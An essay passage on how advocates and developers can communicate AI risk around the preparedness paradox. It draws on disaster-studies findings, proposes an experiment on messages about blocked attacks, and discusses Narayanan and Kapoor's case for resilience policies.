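Advocates outside the companies have less to gain financially, although they too want people to believe their warnings. They can describe the danger along with the work done to prevent it, naming the flaw, the volunteer who repaired it, and the date of the repair. This is more useful than warning only that "AI could help criminals break into hospitals", which gives people no repair to remember if the break-ins never happen. Crediting the people who maintain the software also keeps the story from becoming an advertisement for the model that found the flaw.

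The disaster studies by Gilens, Tinsley and their colleagues give some reason to think this would help. In those studies, people rewarded prevention they knew about and took more care after a near miss they saw as almost a disaster. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether messages like these affect how people judge AI risk after a quiet period.

Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe the same blocked attack to all participants, but vary whether the description names the people and the safeguard involved. They could also vary whether it comes from the developer, an advocate or an independent auditor. They would then ask participants how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, and whether the developer should keep them. If the developer's account made people more sceptical and the auditor's did not, companies would do better to have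 auditors describe the attacks their safeguards block.

Advocates can also support measures that would be worth having even if the risk of an AI catastrophe is low. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should focus on resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to calculate them from. They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

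Their examples include early warning systems, stronger defences against cyberattacks, reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year on detecting new diseases and saves $1.5 billion by containing natural outbreaks. Even if no terrorist ever uses AI to make a virus, the money was well spent. Nobody has to prove that an attack would otherwise have happened, so the preparedness paradox is much less of a problem.

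This approach has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They oppose most attempts to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, partly because relying on a few companies creates single points of failure. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will want some of these restrictions, and will have to defend them by showing that the danger is real. Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the problem, since a government that decides against an expensive safeguard is acting as if the risk were too small to justify it.

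Advocates have to be careful about the credit they claim, even for measures with several benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would be counterproductive to present existing dangers such as bioterrorism as AI risks and give priority to measures specific to AI. If advocates promote disease monitoring mainly as protection against AI and no AI-assisted attack occurs, people may think the monitoring was unnecessary. They would be less likely to make that mistake if advocates also reported the ordinary outbreaks it detected.
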